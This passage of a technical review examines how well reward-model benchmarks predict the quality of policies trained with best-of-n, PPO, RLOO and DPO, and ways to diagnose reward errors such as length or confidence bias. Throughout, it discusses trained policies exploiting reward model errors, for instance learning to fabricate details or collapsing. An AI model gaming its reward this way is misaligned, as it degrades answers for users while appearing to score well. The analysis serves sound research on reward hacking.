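| 70B, UltraFeedback | 73.6 | 61.1 | 62.8 | 58.0 |
| 70B, mixture | 73.9 | 60.6 | 61.8 | 51.5 |

The benchmark scores span 18.8 points, but the averages after PPO span only 1.2, and the reward model with the highest benchmark score produced the weakest policy. All four improved on the initial policy, which averaged 56.8. (The best-of-16 column covers only tests with long answers, so its figures aren't comparable with those for PPO.)

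The training prompts also made a difference. When Ivison and colleagues trained a Llama 3 8B policy against a 70B reward model on UltraFeedback prompts, the policy averaged 65.8. When they added math and coding prompts, the average fell to 58.9 and the reasoning score dropped from 60.8 to 40.6, even though the reward model, and therefore its benchmark score, was the same. The lower scores come from a single run that may have failed for some other reason, and the same change lowered the Tulu 2 policies' scores by less than one point.

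In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) trained nine versions of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, each with a different reward model, and put them on Chatbot Arena, a website where users choose between two anonymous answers. After 12,190 votes, their ratings ranged from 1172 to 1216, each with a margin of error of about 10 points. Four of the nine rated no higher than the original model, which had a rating of 1178. One of those four was trained with Nemotron-4-340B-Reward, by far the largest of the reward models.

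Ranking accuracy on 16,038 pairs that Arena users had already voted on best predicted the trained policies' ratings, with a correlation of 0.77. RewardBench scores correlated negatively with the ratings, but Frick and colleagues had chosen reward models that did well on RewardBench, which left little variation in scores to predict from. With only nine reward models, the 95% confidence interval around 0.77 runs from about 0.2 to 0.95. Frick and colleagues also compared dozens of combinations of measure and prompt category, which inflates the highest correlation.

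Arena users supplied the votes for both the benchmark and the final ratings, as well as most of the training prompts. In Frick and colleagues' second set of test pairs, one model wrote both a correct and an incorrect answer. These pairs are more like what a reward model compares in use, but accuracy on them correlates with the final ratings at only about 0.6, judging by the published scores. Using the same kind of judge for the benchmark and the ratings may therefore have mattered more than using realistic responses.

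Frick and colleagues trained with direct preference optimization (DPO), which fits a policy to a fixed set of pairs. For each of 8,000 prompts, the reward model scored 16 responses from the untrained model, and DPO then raised the probability of the highest-scoring one relative to another from the same 16. The reward model never scored anything the policy wrote later. In this respect the experiment is closer to best-of-16 than to PPO, and Frick and colleagues warn that policies trained with PPO may exploit reward errors more.

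For RM-Bench, Liu and colleagues compared four public reward models with policies that Ivison's team had trained against them using PPO. The policies' results in math, coding and safety had a correlation of 0.55 with RM-Bench accuracy and 0.21 with RewardBench accuracy. The p-value for the RM-Bench correlation, 0.07, corresponds to 12 data points, one for each reward model in each area. The calculation therefore counts three results from the same policy as independent, so the evidence is weaker than the p-value suggests. The reward model trained on the Nectar dataset also ranked third of the four in average RM-Bench accuracy, although its policy came first in Ivison and colleagues' own tests.

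### RewardBench 2 and best-of-16

Malik and colleagues tested the predictive value of RewardBench 2 on a much larger scale. They drew 16 responses per prompt from Tulu 3 8B SFT, an early version of Tulu 3 8B trained only on example answers. The prompts came from seven tests of math, coding, reasoning, factual knowledge, instruction following and general chat. For each of 113 reward models, they graded the responses it scored highest and averaged the results. The correlation between this average and the RewardBench 2 score is 0.87.

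The benchmark's factuality domain was the best single predictor, and its math domain was especially good at predicting results in math and coding. The Focus and Ties domains predicted less, which Malik and colleagues attribute to a lack of downstream tests for the skills those domains measure.

None of the benchmark's responses came from Tulu 3 8B SFT, so this is good evidence that a reward model's ability to rank other models' responses carries over to a particular initial policy's outputs. But Malik and colleagues chose that policy because it made enough mistakes. They also tried three stronger models, including the finished Tulu 3 8B, and found that so many of the 16 responses were correct that choosing among them revealed little about a reward model. With these stronger models, even the results on different downstream tests stopped correlating with one another. The figure of 0.87 therefore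 applies to a policy that often makes mistakes, and it might be lower for a policy that makes fewer.

### PPO and the effect of lineage

Malik and colleagues then used 17 of their own reward models to train Tulu 3 8B SFT with PPO. They took the prompts from the Tulu 3 preference data, set the KL coefficient to 0.05 and averaged scores over nine tests. The initial policy scored 54.1, and a comparable model trained with DPO scored 60.3.

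| Reward model built on | Preference data | Runs | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B | Tulu, in some cases with Skywork | 9 | 49.8–68.5 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| Tulu 3 8B | Tulu, with deliberately reversed labels | 3 | 6.1–41.4 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Tulu, in some cases with Skywork | 3 | 69.5–72.6 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |
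| Tulu 3 8B | Skywork only | 2 | 65.8–67.1 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |

In the nine runs in the top row, the reward model came from the same line of models as the policy, and its training data included the source of the PPO prompts. Reward models with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 produced policies within 1.2 points of one another, and the best policy came from the reward model with the second-lowest benchmark score. Two of the nine runs used the same base model, data, learning rate and number of training passes, yet their policies differ by 0.8 points. Most of the spread among the nine policies could therefore be chance, which would leave little for any benchmark to predict.

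The three reward models built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct have the highest benchmark scores of all 17, but their policies barely improved on the initial policy. One of them scores 69.5 on the benchmark, and its policy scores 56.4. A reward model trained on reversed labels scores 41.4 on the benchmark and produced a policy with the same score of 56.4. On average, policies from the Llama-based reward models scored 4.5 points below those in the top row, a gap much larger than the 1.3-point difference between two Llama-based runs with the same recipe. Policies from the Skywork-only reward models averaged about 2.3 points below the top row.

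Calculated from the individual results, the correlation between benchmark score and policy quality is 0.72 across all 17 runs, but it falls to 0.21 without the one reward model that scored 6.1. Without all three reward models trained on reversed labels, which nobody would use in practice, it is −0.72. For the same 14 reward models, the correlation between benchmark score and best-of-16 results is still 0.65. RewardBench 2 can identify a very bad reward model for PPO, but among the usable ones in this experiment, the one with the highest score produced the worst policy.

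Using another benchmark wouldn't have helped much. The original RewardBench and RM-Bench also score the Llama-based reward models above the nine in the top row. Across the 17 reward models, RewardBench 2 correlates with the other benchmarks at 0.89 to 0.97.

Malik and colleagues call the difference between matched and mismatched reward models an on-policy and off-policy factor. But all 17 reward models scored on-policy outputs during PPO, and all scored the same off-policy responses on the benchmark. The reward models differed in their origin and in the prompts they were trained on. The experiment doesn't test whether the policy's own responses would make a better benchmark.

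The best-of-16 results give some reason to doubt that auditing the initial policy's outputs would have caught the problem. The Llama-based reward models chose better among those outputs than any of the others, so an audit that looked only at the reward model's choices would have recommended them too. Their failure in PPO must have come from something else, such as the sizes of the score gaps or errors on outputs that appeared later in training. The comparison isn't exact, because the two experiments used different prompts and partly different tests.

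There are also only five mismatched runs, and some are similar. Two of the Llama-based runs share a recipe, and the Skywork-only runs differ mainly in the number of training passes. Still, all five ended below all nine matched runs, so chance is an unlikely explanation for the overall pattern. The Skywork-only reward models also differ from the others in more than their prompts. The matched reward models had learned from the initial policy's own outputs, because the Tulu data contain responses from Tulu 3 8B SFT. The Skywork set is also smaller, with 80,000 comparisons against 270,000. Any of these differences could have contributed.

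All 17 reward models use the policy's tokenizer, the component that splits text into units, because PPO with two tokenizers is harder to implement. The experiment therefore includes no reward models from the Qwen or Gemma families. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Tulu 3 8B both come from the pretrained model Llama 3.1 8B and differ only in later training. If that small a difference can lead to a four-point drop, a reward model from another family might do worse still, but this experiment didn't test that. Wang and colleagues did cross the Qwen and Llama families, and found that the choice between their two reward models affected how often the policies invented details more than whether the families matched.

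The runs also don't establish why lineage matters. Malik and colleagues repeated the mismatched runs with a KL coefficient of 0.0325, and the gap remained. That change has the same effect on the objective as multiplying every score by about 1.5, so a small difference in score scale is unlikely to be the cause, but a larger one could be. Because reward models slightly favor text from their own base model, a Llama-based one might push a Tulu policy to write more like Llama without improving its answers, but Malik and colleagues didn't test this explanation. They advise developers to apply a high-scoring reward model's training recipe to a model from their own policy's lineage, instead of downloading the finished reward model.

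### A benchmark for personal preferences

*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tests a different kind of quality: how well an answer fits a particular user's wishes. Each of its 2,830 questions comes from a user whose wishes are known, such as wanting advice on how to raise a problem with a supervisor. Gemini 3 Flash wrote two good answers to each question, one that met the user's wishes and one that avoided them. The best reward model chose correctly about three quarters of the time without seeing the user's profile.

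To test how well the benchmark predicts policy performance, Ma and colleagues used six reward models with a very small policy, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, and had a larger Qwen model judge whether the answers met each user's wishes. The benchmark's ranking of the reward models has a rank correlation of 0.26 with the judged ranking for best-of-16 and 0.37 for PPO, compared with at most 0.14 for two earlier personalized benchmarks. With six reward models, about one random ordering in four reaches 0.37, so the result is compatible with no relationship. Ma and colleagues emphasize another measure, which gives most of the weight to the top of the ranking. Their benchmark reaches 0.93 on it for PPO, where it correctly puts InternLM2 7B first.

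The reward model that the benchmark ranks last, InternLM2 1.8B, produced the second-best results with both methods, but with InternLM2 20B, the policy's average score fell from 0.14 to 0.08 after PPO. Ma and colleagues trained without a KL penalty, which usually limits how much a policy exploits reward errors. The policy trained with one reward model scored 0.36 on lifestyle questions and 0.02 on questions about society, which suggests that training had partly collapsed. Ma and colleagues report narrow confidence intervals for benchmark accuracy, but these reflect the number of test questions, not how much the results would vary if they repeated the training.

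The benchmark predicted PPO results poorly, but best-of-16 results predicted them almost perfectly. The two rankings of the six reward models differ only in the order of fourth and fifth place, a correlation of 0.94. In this study, testing each reward model on the initial policy's own outputs was therefore far more informative than the benchmark. The same comparison for Malik and colleagues' 14 usable reward models gives a correlation of −0.54, mainly because of the Llama-based ones. Across the two studies, on-policy selection is a promising but unreliable test.

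### Why best-of-n is easier to predict than PPO

A benchmark item and best-of-n require nearly the same thing of a reward model. On RewardBench 2 it has to score one good response above three bad ones, and in best-of-16 a good response above 15 others. Both depend only on the order of the scores, whereas PPO also depends on how far apart the scores are, as Razin and colleagues' theorems show.

Best-of-n also leaves the policy unchanged, so a bad choice on one question doesn't affect the next, and the average over thousands of questions reflects how often the reward model is right. In PPO, rewarding a bad answer changes the policy and makes similar answers more common, and the reward model scores those answers at the next step. A benchmark that measures how often the reward model is wrong therefore captures most of what matters for best-of-n, but it doesn't measure whether errors reinforce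 one another.

The policy's ability, the training prompts and the KL coefficient limit how much any reward model can improve PPO results, which may be why Malik and colleagues' matched runs all end near the DPO result. Malik and colleagues also report the best checkpoint from each reward model's runs. This is a sensible way to measure what a reward model can do for a policy, but it hides any decline later in training, when exploitation of reward errors would be most visible. The leveling-off may partly reflect this choice of checkpoint.

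Sample size explains only part of the difference between the results for 113 reward models and those for 17, since the correlations of 0.65 and −0.72 come from the same 14 reward models. Best-of-n also wasn't more predictable in every study. Ma and colleagues found slightly higher correlations for PPO, but they tested too few reward models to put much weight on the difference.

### Choosing a reward model and finding its errors

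A correlation across reward models can help a developer choose one. RewardBench 2 scores work well for making this choice for best-of-n with a policy like Tulu 3 8B SFT. For PPO, the evidence supports using a benchmark to reject very weak reward models and then comparing the remaining ones on the policy to be trained.

A benchmark that predicts how well policies score may not show which errors they will exploit. Suppose that every reward model in a study overrates invented details, and that this lowers each trained policy's score by ten points. Subtracting the same amount from every score doesn't change the correlation, so a benchmark could reach a correlation of 1 even though every policy had learned to fabricate. Shared errors are common in practice. When Liu and colleagues paired a correct answer with a wrong one in a more elaborate style, most of the nearly 40 reward models they tested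 did no better than guessing. Comparing these models would reveal little about how their shared bias affects a policy.

Averages also hide errors. Two reward models with the same accuracy can train policies with opposite faults, as Wang and colleagues' pair did. Downstream results are averages too, so a policy that gains two points in math and loses two in truthfulness looks unchanged, although it may have exploited a reward model error. When Ivison and colleagues ran PPO for longer, for example, results on a chat benchmark with an automatic judge kept improving while math and instruction following got worse.

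In 2024, Frick and colleagues found that a reward model's accuracy on its weakest prompt categories predicted the Arena ratings slightly better than its average accuracy did, with a correlation of up to 0.80. They suggest that a policy can exploit any weak area during training. Their results are consistent with this but don't show which area a policy exploited, and DPO on a fixed set of responses gives a policy little opportunity to find weaknesses.

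Liu and colleagues measured how well each of their four reward models chose correct chat answers over more elaborately styled wrong ones, and how much the trained policies' results on a chat benchmark depended on length and formatting. The better a reward model resisted style, the less its policy's results depended on it. This links a specific reward error to the corresponding behavior, which an overall correlation does not do. However, the evidence comes from four reward models trained on different datasets, which could have affected both measurements in other ways.

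All of these studies keep the policy fixed and vary the reward model, so they can't show how one reward model's errors would affect different policies. They also don't isolate the effect of where the test responses come from. Wen and colleagues varied that source in experiments with their ten reward models.

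## Experiments that change where the test responses come from

If other models' responses are a poor test of how a reward model will treat a given policy, then testing on the policy's own responses should predict training results better. Experiments that have tried this have produced conflicting results, partly because changing the responses usually changes other things too. Test responses can differ from those the reward model scores in use in three ways: which model wrote them, how good they are, and which prompts they answer. The reward model's lineage can also differ from the policy's, whatever the test contains.

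### Ten reward models with different amounts of label noise

*Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, which Wen and colleagues presented at ICLR in 2025, reports an early test that is also the most direct. They built ten reward models from Llama 3 8B Instruct using the same set of about 105,000 comparisons, but reversed the labels on a different share of the pairs for each model. The reversals overlap, so the models form a single scale from clean to noisy. Each model served as the gold model for the other nine, which gives 90 combinations of gold model and proxy.

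The initial policy was also Llama 3 8B Instruct. Wen and colleagues optimized it against each reward model on 2,733 prompts from the original RewardBench, once with best-of-1280 and once with PPO without a KL penalty. They measured the outcome with the normalised drop ratio,

$$\mathrm{NDR}=\frac{J_G(\pi)-J_G(\pi_0)}{J_G(\pi_G)-J_G(\pi_0)},$$

where $J_G$ is the average gold score of a policy's outputs, $\pi_0$ the initial policy, $\pi$ the policy optimized against the proxy, and $\pi_G$ the policy optimized in the same way against the gold model. If the initial policy averages 1.0, the proxy brings it to 2.5 and the gold model would have brought it to 3.0, the ratio is 0.75. Despite the name, a higher ratio means less regret.

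They then measured each proxy's accuracy, meaning its agreement with the gold model, on the original RewardBench pairs and on new pairs in which a single model wrote both responses. The table gives the Spearman rank correlation between accuracy and the ratio.

| Source of the test responses | Best-of-1280 | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Original RewardBench pairs, many models | 0.753 | 0.610 |
| Llama 3 8B, the initial policy | 0.644 | 0.648 |
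| Qwen2 7B | 0.680 | 0.603 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.680 | 0.580 |
| Vicuna 7B | 0.703 | 0.527 |

The policy's own responses were the worst source for predicting best-of-n and the best for predicting PPO. The best-of-n result is both more surprising, because best-of-n selects from exactly the distribution that produced these test responses, and better supported. When Wen and colleagues redrew the test responses 64 times, the correlations varied by about 0.04, so the best-of-n gap of 0.109 is well outside that variation, while the PPO gap of 0.038 is within it. The PPO correlations are also less stable than the redraws suggest, since an appendix on KL penalties reports 0.484 rather than 0.610 for the same ten reward models, again with the penalty at zero.

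Wen and colleagues conclude that a good test may not need responses from the policy, but their design makes that conclusion likely. Their ten reward models share a base model and training prompts and differ only in label noise, which probably makes a reward model worse on every kind of response. If so, any reasonable set of responses will put the ten in roughly the right order. The appendix also covers reward models built from Qwen2.5 models of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, and others trained on different amounts of data, but only for best-of-n. Accuracy predicted best-of-n results much less well when the amount of data varied.

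### Reward models trained on different responses

Razin and colleagues varied the source of the reward models' training responses, which Wen and colleagues held fixed. Their initial policy was Pythia 2.8B, a small open model that they had first trained on example answers, and they built five reward models from it. All five learned from the same prompts but differed in the share of prompts whose two responses came from the policy itself. The responses to the remaining prompts came from UltraFeedback and were written by other models. A public reward model, ArmoRM, labeled all the pairs and served as the gold model.

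They created a sixth reward model by dividing ArmoRM's scores by 1,000 on half of the prompts, which leaves every ranking correct but removes most of the spread in scores on those prompts. They measured accuracy on the same 500 training prompts twice, once with the policy's own responses and once with responses from UltraFeedback. Finally, they trained the policy against each reward model with RLOO, a policy gradient method that compares each response's score with the scores of other responses to the same prompt.

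| Prompts with the policy's own responses in reward model training | On-policy accuracy | Off-policy accuracy | Reward variance | Place by gold improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 66.0% | 63.0% | 0.630 | 3 |
| 75% | 65.6% | 73.2% | 0.616 | 2 |
| 50% | 64.0% | 75.8% | 0.555 | 1 |
| 25% | 61.6% | 75.4% | 0.438 | 4 |
| 0% | 58.7% | 76.2% | 0.314 | 6 |
| ArmoRM with reduced spread | 100% | 100% | 0.111 | 5 |

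The places in the last column are for the first epoch of training. They follow from the rank correlations that Razin and colleagues published, because only one order of the six reward models can produce them. Over all six, improvement has a rank correlation of 0.71 with reward variance, 0.20 with on-policy accuracy and −0.54 with off-policy accuracy. The correlation with on-policy accuracy is so low because of the altered copy of ArmoRM, which nobody would use in practice. Among the five ordinary reward models, the correlation is 0.6 for on-policy accuracy and −0.3 for off-policy accuracy.

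Five reward models are a very small sample, but the pattern recurred when the researchers repeated the experiment with a smaller policy and then varied its initial training data, the gold model and the way they normalized scores. For these four versions, the same calculation gives correlations of 0.3 to 0.9 for on-policy accuracy and −0.3 to −0.9 for off-policy accuracy. The reward model trained only on other models' responses ranked last every time. Reward variance never predicted the order of the five models better than on-policy accuracy did.

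In this experiment, a developer who chose by accuracy on other models' responses would have picked the worst reward model. This conflicts with Wen and colleagues' result because the candidate reward models were different. Here, training a reward model on one source of responses made it better on that source and worse on the other, so the two tests ranked the candidates in nearly opposite orders. Public reward models were trained on many different collections of responses, which makes them more like Razin and colleagues' five than like copies of one model with added noise. The experiment is still an extreme case, because the training data came from the same policy that the reward models later scored. It also covers only early training, since one epoch took the policy through half of the prompts.

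A later experiment in *Chasing the Tail* (2025) used a larger policy, Qwen3 8B Base, and also varied the responses used to train the reward model. One reward model was trained on pairs of responses from the policy, another on pairs from the much stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro, and a third on both. GPT-4.1 labeled the pairs and later judged the trained policies. The policy won 26.8% of comparisons after training against the first reward model, 22.4% after the second and 30.7% after the third. Its scores on HealthBench, a test of medical advice, were 0.304, 0.280 and 0.303. Adding Gemini's responses therefore improved only the win rate, which was judged by the same model that had labeled the training pairs. The paper suggests that the reward model had picked up superficial features that GPT-4.1 prefers.

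### How good the test responses are

The response sources in Wen and colleagues' experiment differ in quality as well as origin. To separate the two, the team collected many responses to each prompt, ranked them by gold score and built test pairs from chosen parts of the ranking. For best-of-n, accuracy predicted results best when the better response came from the middle of the ranking and the worse one from lower down. For PPO, it predicted best when the better response came from near the top and the worse one from the middle. The choice of ranks affected the correlations more than the choice of model.

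Their explanation is that PPO moves the policy further, toward responses that the gold model ranks highly, so the reward model's judgment of good responses matters more. This may also explain the results in the table of sources. Apart from a tie, the four single-model sources rank in opposite orders for best-of-n and PPO. Vicuna, the oldest and probably the weakest of the four, is the best source for best-of-n and the worst for PPO. If weaker models supply weaker responses, response quality alone could produce this pattern, although neighboring figures in the table are too close to rank with confidence.

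For PPO, the best test responses would therefore be the ones the policy writes later in training, and samples from the initial policy are only a substitute. Another model's good answers may resemble those later responses more closely than the policy's own early answers do.

Quality also affects what an accuracy figure means. Wen and colleagues analyze a simple case in which a reward model's score is the gold score plus independent noise, both normally distributed, with standard deviations $\sigma_G$ and $\sigma$. They solve for the accuracy numerically, but it has a short form:

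$$\mathrm{acc}=\frac12+\frac1\pi\arcsin\sqrt{\frac{\sigma_G^2}{\sigma_G^2+\sigma^2}}.$$

The fraction under the root is also the share of any gain in the reward model's score that reflects a real gain in quality. With the same noise of 1 in its scores, a reward model is 75% accurate on responses whose quality has a standard deviation of 1, and 85% accurate if that standard deviation is 2.

In a second experiment, Razin and colleagues tested four public reward models on six small policies. The reward models disagreed with the gold model on 14% to 20% of the UltraFeedback pairs, but on 24% to 36% of pairs from the policies. Two samples from one policy are usually closer in quality than responses from two different models, and closer pairs are harder to rank. A drop in accuracy of this size therefore doesn't show that a policy's outputs contain a kind of error that the benchmark lacks.

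When a reward model's errors behave like independent noise, selecting harder for its score can never lower average quality, but not every error behaves this way. When Wen and colleagues used the cleanest reward model as gold, the gold score hardly fell as best-of-n selected from more samples. When they instead used the one with 15% of its labels reversed, the gold score fell noticeably for nearly every proxy, including proxies about as accurate as those in the first case.

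They also recommend using more responses per prompt. When they used five responses per prompt instead of two, the correlation rose from 0.635 to 0.656 for best-of-n and from 0.642 to 0.671 for PPO. For a fixed total number of scored responses, adding responses per prompt generally helped more than adding prompts. When they instead fixed the number of comparisons annotators would have to make, this advantage disappeared for PPO.

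### Discounting errors that should do no harm

Another approach keeps the test responses and changes how to count the errors. Shang and colleagues base theirs on their finding that a wrong score below the policy's average usually does no harm. For a set $S$ of prompts $x$, each with a preferred response $y^+$ and dispreferred responses $y_1^-,\dots,y_K^-$, they define harm-aware accuracy as

$$\mathrm{HAcc}(r_P;S)=\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{S}\mathbb{1}\Big[\max_k r_P(x,y_k^-)<\max\{r_P(x,y^+),\,\bar V_P(x;\theta)\}\Big],$$

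where $\bar V_P(x;\theta)$ is the average score of ten responses that the initial policy writes to the same prompt. A misranked item counts as correct if every dispreferred response scores below that average.

In the earlier example where the reward model scored fabrications 1.2 and mediocre answers 1, policy A's average score was 1.31. Harm-aware accuracy therefore counts a pair as correct for policy A even when the reward model wrongly ranks a fabricated answer above a mediocre one. For a policy that gives 10% good answers, 85% mediocre ones and 5% fabrications, the average is 1.11, and the same pair counts as an error. The measure depends on the policy even though the policy wrote neither response.

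Shang and colleagues tested the measure with four initial policies of one to three billion parameters and 13 public reward models. They trained each combination three times with RLOO on UltraFeedback prompts, and ArmoRM again served as the gold model. They computed accuracy on RewardBench 2 and on 500 of the training prompts with UltraFeedback's responses, using the gold model's labels for both. The table shows the rank correlation between each measure and the improvement in gold score, calculated from their published results.

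| Initial policy | Accuracy, training prompts | Harm-aware accuracy | Harm-aware, weighted | Accuracy, RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B Instruct | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.3 | −0.2 |
| Llama 3.2 1B Instruct | −0.1 | 0.4 | 0.3 | −0.4 |
| OLMo 2 1B SFT | −0.2 | −0.2 | 0.1 | −0.9 |
| Qwen3 1.7B Base | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.2 |

Harm-aware accuracy predicts better than ordinary accuracy for the two Llama policies, where the reward model it ranks first also produced the largest improvement. Choosing by ordinary accuracy would have lost 26% of that improvement for the larger Llama policy and 18% for the smaller. For OLMo, harm-aware accuracy led to a slightly worse choice than ordinary accuracy. For Qwen, it changed almost nothing, because this base model writes such poor answers that UltraFeedback's responses nearly always score above its average, which leaves hardly any errors to discount.

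Shang and colleagues stress that all the correlations on training prompts are below 0.4. With 13 reward models, a correlation below about 0.55 could plausibly be due to chance. The choice of gold model also has a large effect. When they replaced ArmoRM with a Skywork reward model for the smaller Llama policy, their results give correlations of about 0.8 for ordinary accuracy and 0.9 for harm-aware accuracy. Five of the 13 reward models belong to the same Skywork series as that gold model, which inflates both correlations, but without those five the correlations are still about 0.5 and 0.7.

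The weighted version gives more weight to test items whose responses the policy is more likely to write. This helped only for OLMo, although in theory it should help generally because errors on improbable outputs have little effect on training. Shang and colleagues infer that such errors are not the main reason accuracy predicts so poorly.

Their formula supports only a weaker conclusion because it weights each response by its average probability per token (a geometric mean) instead of the probability of the whole response. The average is meant to keep the numbers manageable and avoid penalizing long responses. Take two responses of 200 tokens, one with an average token probability of 0.5 and the other with 0.4. The policy is about $10^{19}$ times more likely to write the first, but the weights differ only by a factor of 1.25. The weighting therefore barely separates responses the policy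 might write from those it never would, and the experiment leaves open whether that separation would help.

### When the prompts differ

The last column of the table has the lowest figures. For three of the four policies, reward models that did better on RewardBench 2 tended to produce less improvement. For OLMo, ranking the reward models by improvement almost completely reverses their order on RewardBench 2, and this remains true if the trained policies are ranked by how often a GPT-4 judge preferred them to the initial policy. The reward model with the highest accuracy on RewardBench 2, built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, improved OLMo the least of all 13.

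Other models wrote the UltraFeedback responses too, so this experiment doesn't compare off-policy with on-policy responses. Shang and colleagues attribute the difference to the prompts, but RewardBench 2 also has a different mix of responses and three wrong answers per prompt, so the experiment doesn't isolate the prompts completely.

Training speed may explain part of the reversal. RM-Gemma-2B scored lowest on RewardBench 2, at 39%, but produced the second-largest improvement for both OLMo and the larger Llama policy. Among the four public reward models in Razin and colleagues' second experiment, it had the highest reward variance for every policy. Shang and colleagues trained for only two passes over the prompts, so a reward model that changes the policy quickly has an advantage.

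Wen and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite a growing share of the test prompts, either rewording them or replacing them with new prompts of the same type. Rewording made little difference for best-of-n, but for PPO the correlation fell steadily as the share of rewritten prompts grew.

They also divided the prompts by subject. With best-of-n, accuracy on math prompts correlated at 0.61 with results in math, while accuracy on other subjects reached at most 0.34. With PPO, accuracy on math prompts was the worst predictor of math results, at 0.15, and accuracy on safety prompts was the best, at 0.31. This is probably because a PPO update on one prompt changes the answers to others. A developer who sees a high error rate on a benchmark's math section can expect trouble with math in best-of-n, but in PPO the effect may appear in another subject.

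### The same reward model with different policies

A benchmark's value for a particular policy depends on how much outcomes vary between policies. In Shang and colleagues' results, the reward model InternLM2 1.8B agreed with the gold model on 82.8% of the UltraFeedback pairs, which was middling among the 13 reward models.

| Initial policy | Change in gold score | Wins against the initial policy | Harm-aware accuracy |
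|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 1B SFT | +0.28 | 63% | 85.4% |
| Llama 3.2 3B Instruct | +0.22 | 70% | 89.2% |
| Qwen3 1.7B Base | −0.97 | 19% | 83.2% |
| Llama 3.2 1B Instruct | −1.95 | 1% | 85.0% |

This was the largest improvement that any of the 13 reward models produced for OLMo, but the smaller Llama policy collapsed in all three runs. The most likely explanation is that two of the policies learned to exploit an error during training and the other two did not. Harm-aware accuracy is almost the same for the best and worst outcomes, even though it takes the policy into account.

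The public reward models that Razin and colleagues tested show smaller differences of the same kind. The reward model with the highest accuracy on UltraFeedback pairs produced the largest improvement for one of the six policies. The one with the highest on-policy accuracy did so for three policies and tied for a fourth. But GRM-Llama-3.2-3B, which had the highest score on the original RewardBench, was the best for four. Many of the differences are within the variation between runs, so with ordinary reward models, on-policy accuracy hasn't shown a clear advantage over a benchmark.

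Lineage is the only mismatch that new test responses cannot remove, because it concerns the reward model itself. It may explain why Malik and colleagues' mismatched PPO runs produced weaker policies, but it does not explain the InternLM2 case. The InternLM2 reward model shares no base model with any of the four policies, yet it helped the larger of the two Llamas and failed worst with the smaller.

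These experiments suggest an order of priority for a developer preparing test pairs. For policy gradient training, the prompts should come from the training set, and the better responses should be as good as those the developer expects the policy to learn to produce. The policy's own responses are most useful when the candidate reward models learned from different sources. Even a test that meets all these conditions could miss a collapse like the smaller Llama policy's, because the test responses are written before training and that policy began to produce its collapsed outputs only during training.

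## Whether the feature blamed for benchmark errors is the one a policy exploits

A developer can't tell from a count of errors what to repair, so researchers usually try to name a cause. They may conclude that a reward model overrates answers that are long, confident or full of bullet points. Such a diagnosis suggests a correction, such as subtracting points for length. It also implies that a policy trained without the correction will write longer answers. Both assume that the feature that causes errors on the test pairs also raises the scores of the policy's own responses.

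### How researchers name a cause

The simplest method is to group the misranked pairs by some visible property. If the reward model scored the longer response higher in most of them, length is a suspected cause. Regression handles several properties at once by approximating the scores as a weighted sum of measured features, such as word count and the number of hedging phrases. Researchers interpret the weights as the reward model's preferences.

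Other methods examine the reward model's hidden states. Because the score is usually a linear function of the final hidden state, a researcher can search that state for a direction that corresponds to a feature. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) tests a linear probe of this kind for length. The probe's direction is the difference between the average hidden states of long and short responses to the same prompts, and the method removes that direction from every hidden state before the reward model computes the score.

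With a sparse autoencoder, researchers don't have to choose a feature in advance. It is a separate network that approximates each hidden state $h$ by a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Training minimizes

$$\|h-\mathrm{Dec}(f)\|^2+\alpha\|f\|_1,$$

where $f$ lists how active each feature is, $\mathrm{Dec}$ turns that list back into a hidden state, and $\alpha$ sets the price of using many features. Researchers then label each feature by examining the text that activates it. *SAFER* (2025) applies the method to the chosen and rejected responses in a safety dataset and keeps the features with the highest relevance rating. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) builds the autoencoder into the reward model, so that researchers can trace each score to a small number of features.

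A feature's label describes the text in which researchers found it active, but other text may activate it too. *SparseRM* (2025), which uses such features to predict preferences, lists the strongest ones for TruthfulQA, a test built around popular misconceptions. The list includes "WRONG, untrue remarks" and "Negation or disagreement". True answers on such a test often deny a common belief, so a negation feature could help identify them. A policy could activate the same feature by denying true claims.

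Contrastive methods compare versions of a response that differ in one respect. *SteerRM* (2026) generates pairs of responses with different formats or styles, finds the sparse autoencoder features related to format, and suppresses them at inference, without retraining the reward model. If the content stays the same within each pair, the comparison is better evidence of a cause than grouping or regression, which can attribute errors to a feature that has no effect on the score.

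### A worked case with length and confidence

Suppose a reward model's score equals the confidence of a response. Confidence and length are both normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. On the benchmark they correlate at 0.6, perhaps because the stronger models in its pool write longer, more confident answers. A researcher who measures only length will find that the score rises by 0.6 on average for each standard deviation of length, and that the longer response gets the higher score in 70% of random pairs. Length looks like the cause, and the obvious correction is to subtract 0.6 times the length from every score.

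Length and confidence correlate at −0.2 in the policy's outputs. This is plausible because language models can hedge and elaborate more when uncertain.

| | Benchmark responses | Policy's outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation of length and confidence | 0.6 | −0.2 |
| Slope of score on length, before correction | 0.6 | −0.2 |
| Slope of score on length, after correction | 0 | −0.8 |
| Longer response scores higher, before correction | 70% | 44% |
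| Longer response scores higher, after correction | 50% | 28% |
| Slope of score on confidence, before correction | 1 | 1 |
| Slope of score on confidence, after correction | 0.64 | 1.12 |

On the benchmark, the correction does what the researcher wanted. On the policy's outputs, shorter responses already scored slightly higher, and the correction makes that tendency four times as strong. It also increases the reward for confidence, because the policy's confident responses tend to be short and lose little to a length penalty, whereas those on the benchmark tend to be long, so the penalty offsets part of their higher score.

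If training reaches the maximum of the KL-penalized objective, the average of each feature moves by its slope divided by $\beta$. With $\beta=1$, the original reward model raises the policy's average confidence by 1 standard deviation, and the corrected one raises it by 1.12. If the policy had the benchmark's correlation of 0.6 between length and confidence, the corrected model would have raised it by only 0.64. The correction reduces the pressure toward confidence if a policy's longer responses are more confident, and adds to it if they are less confident.

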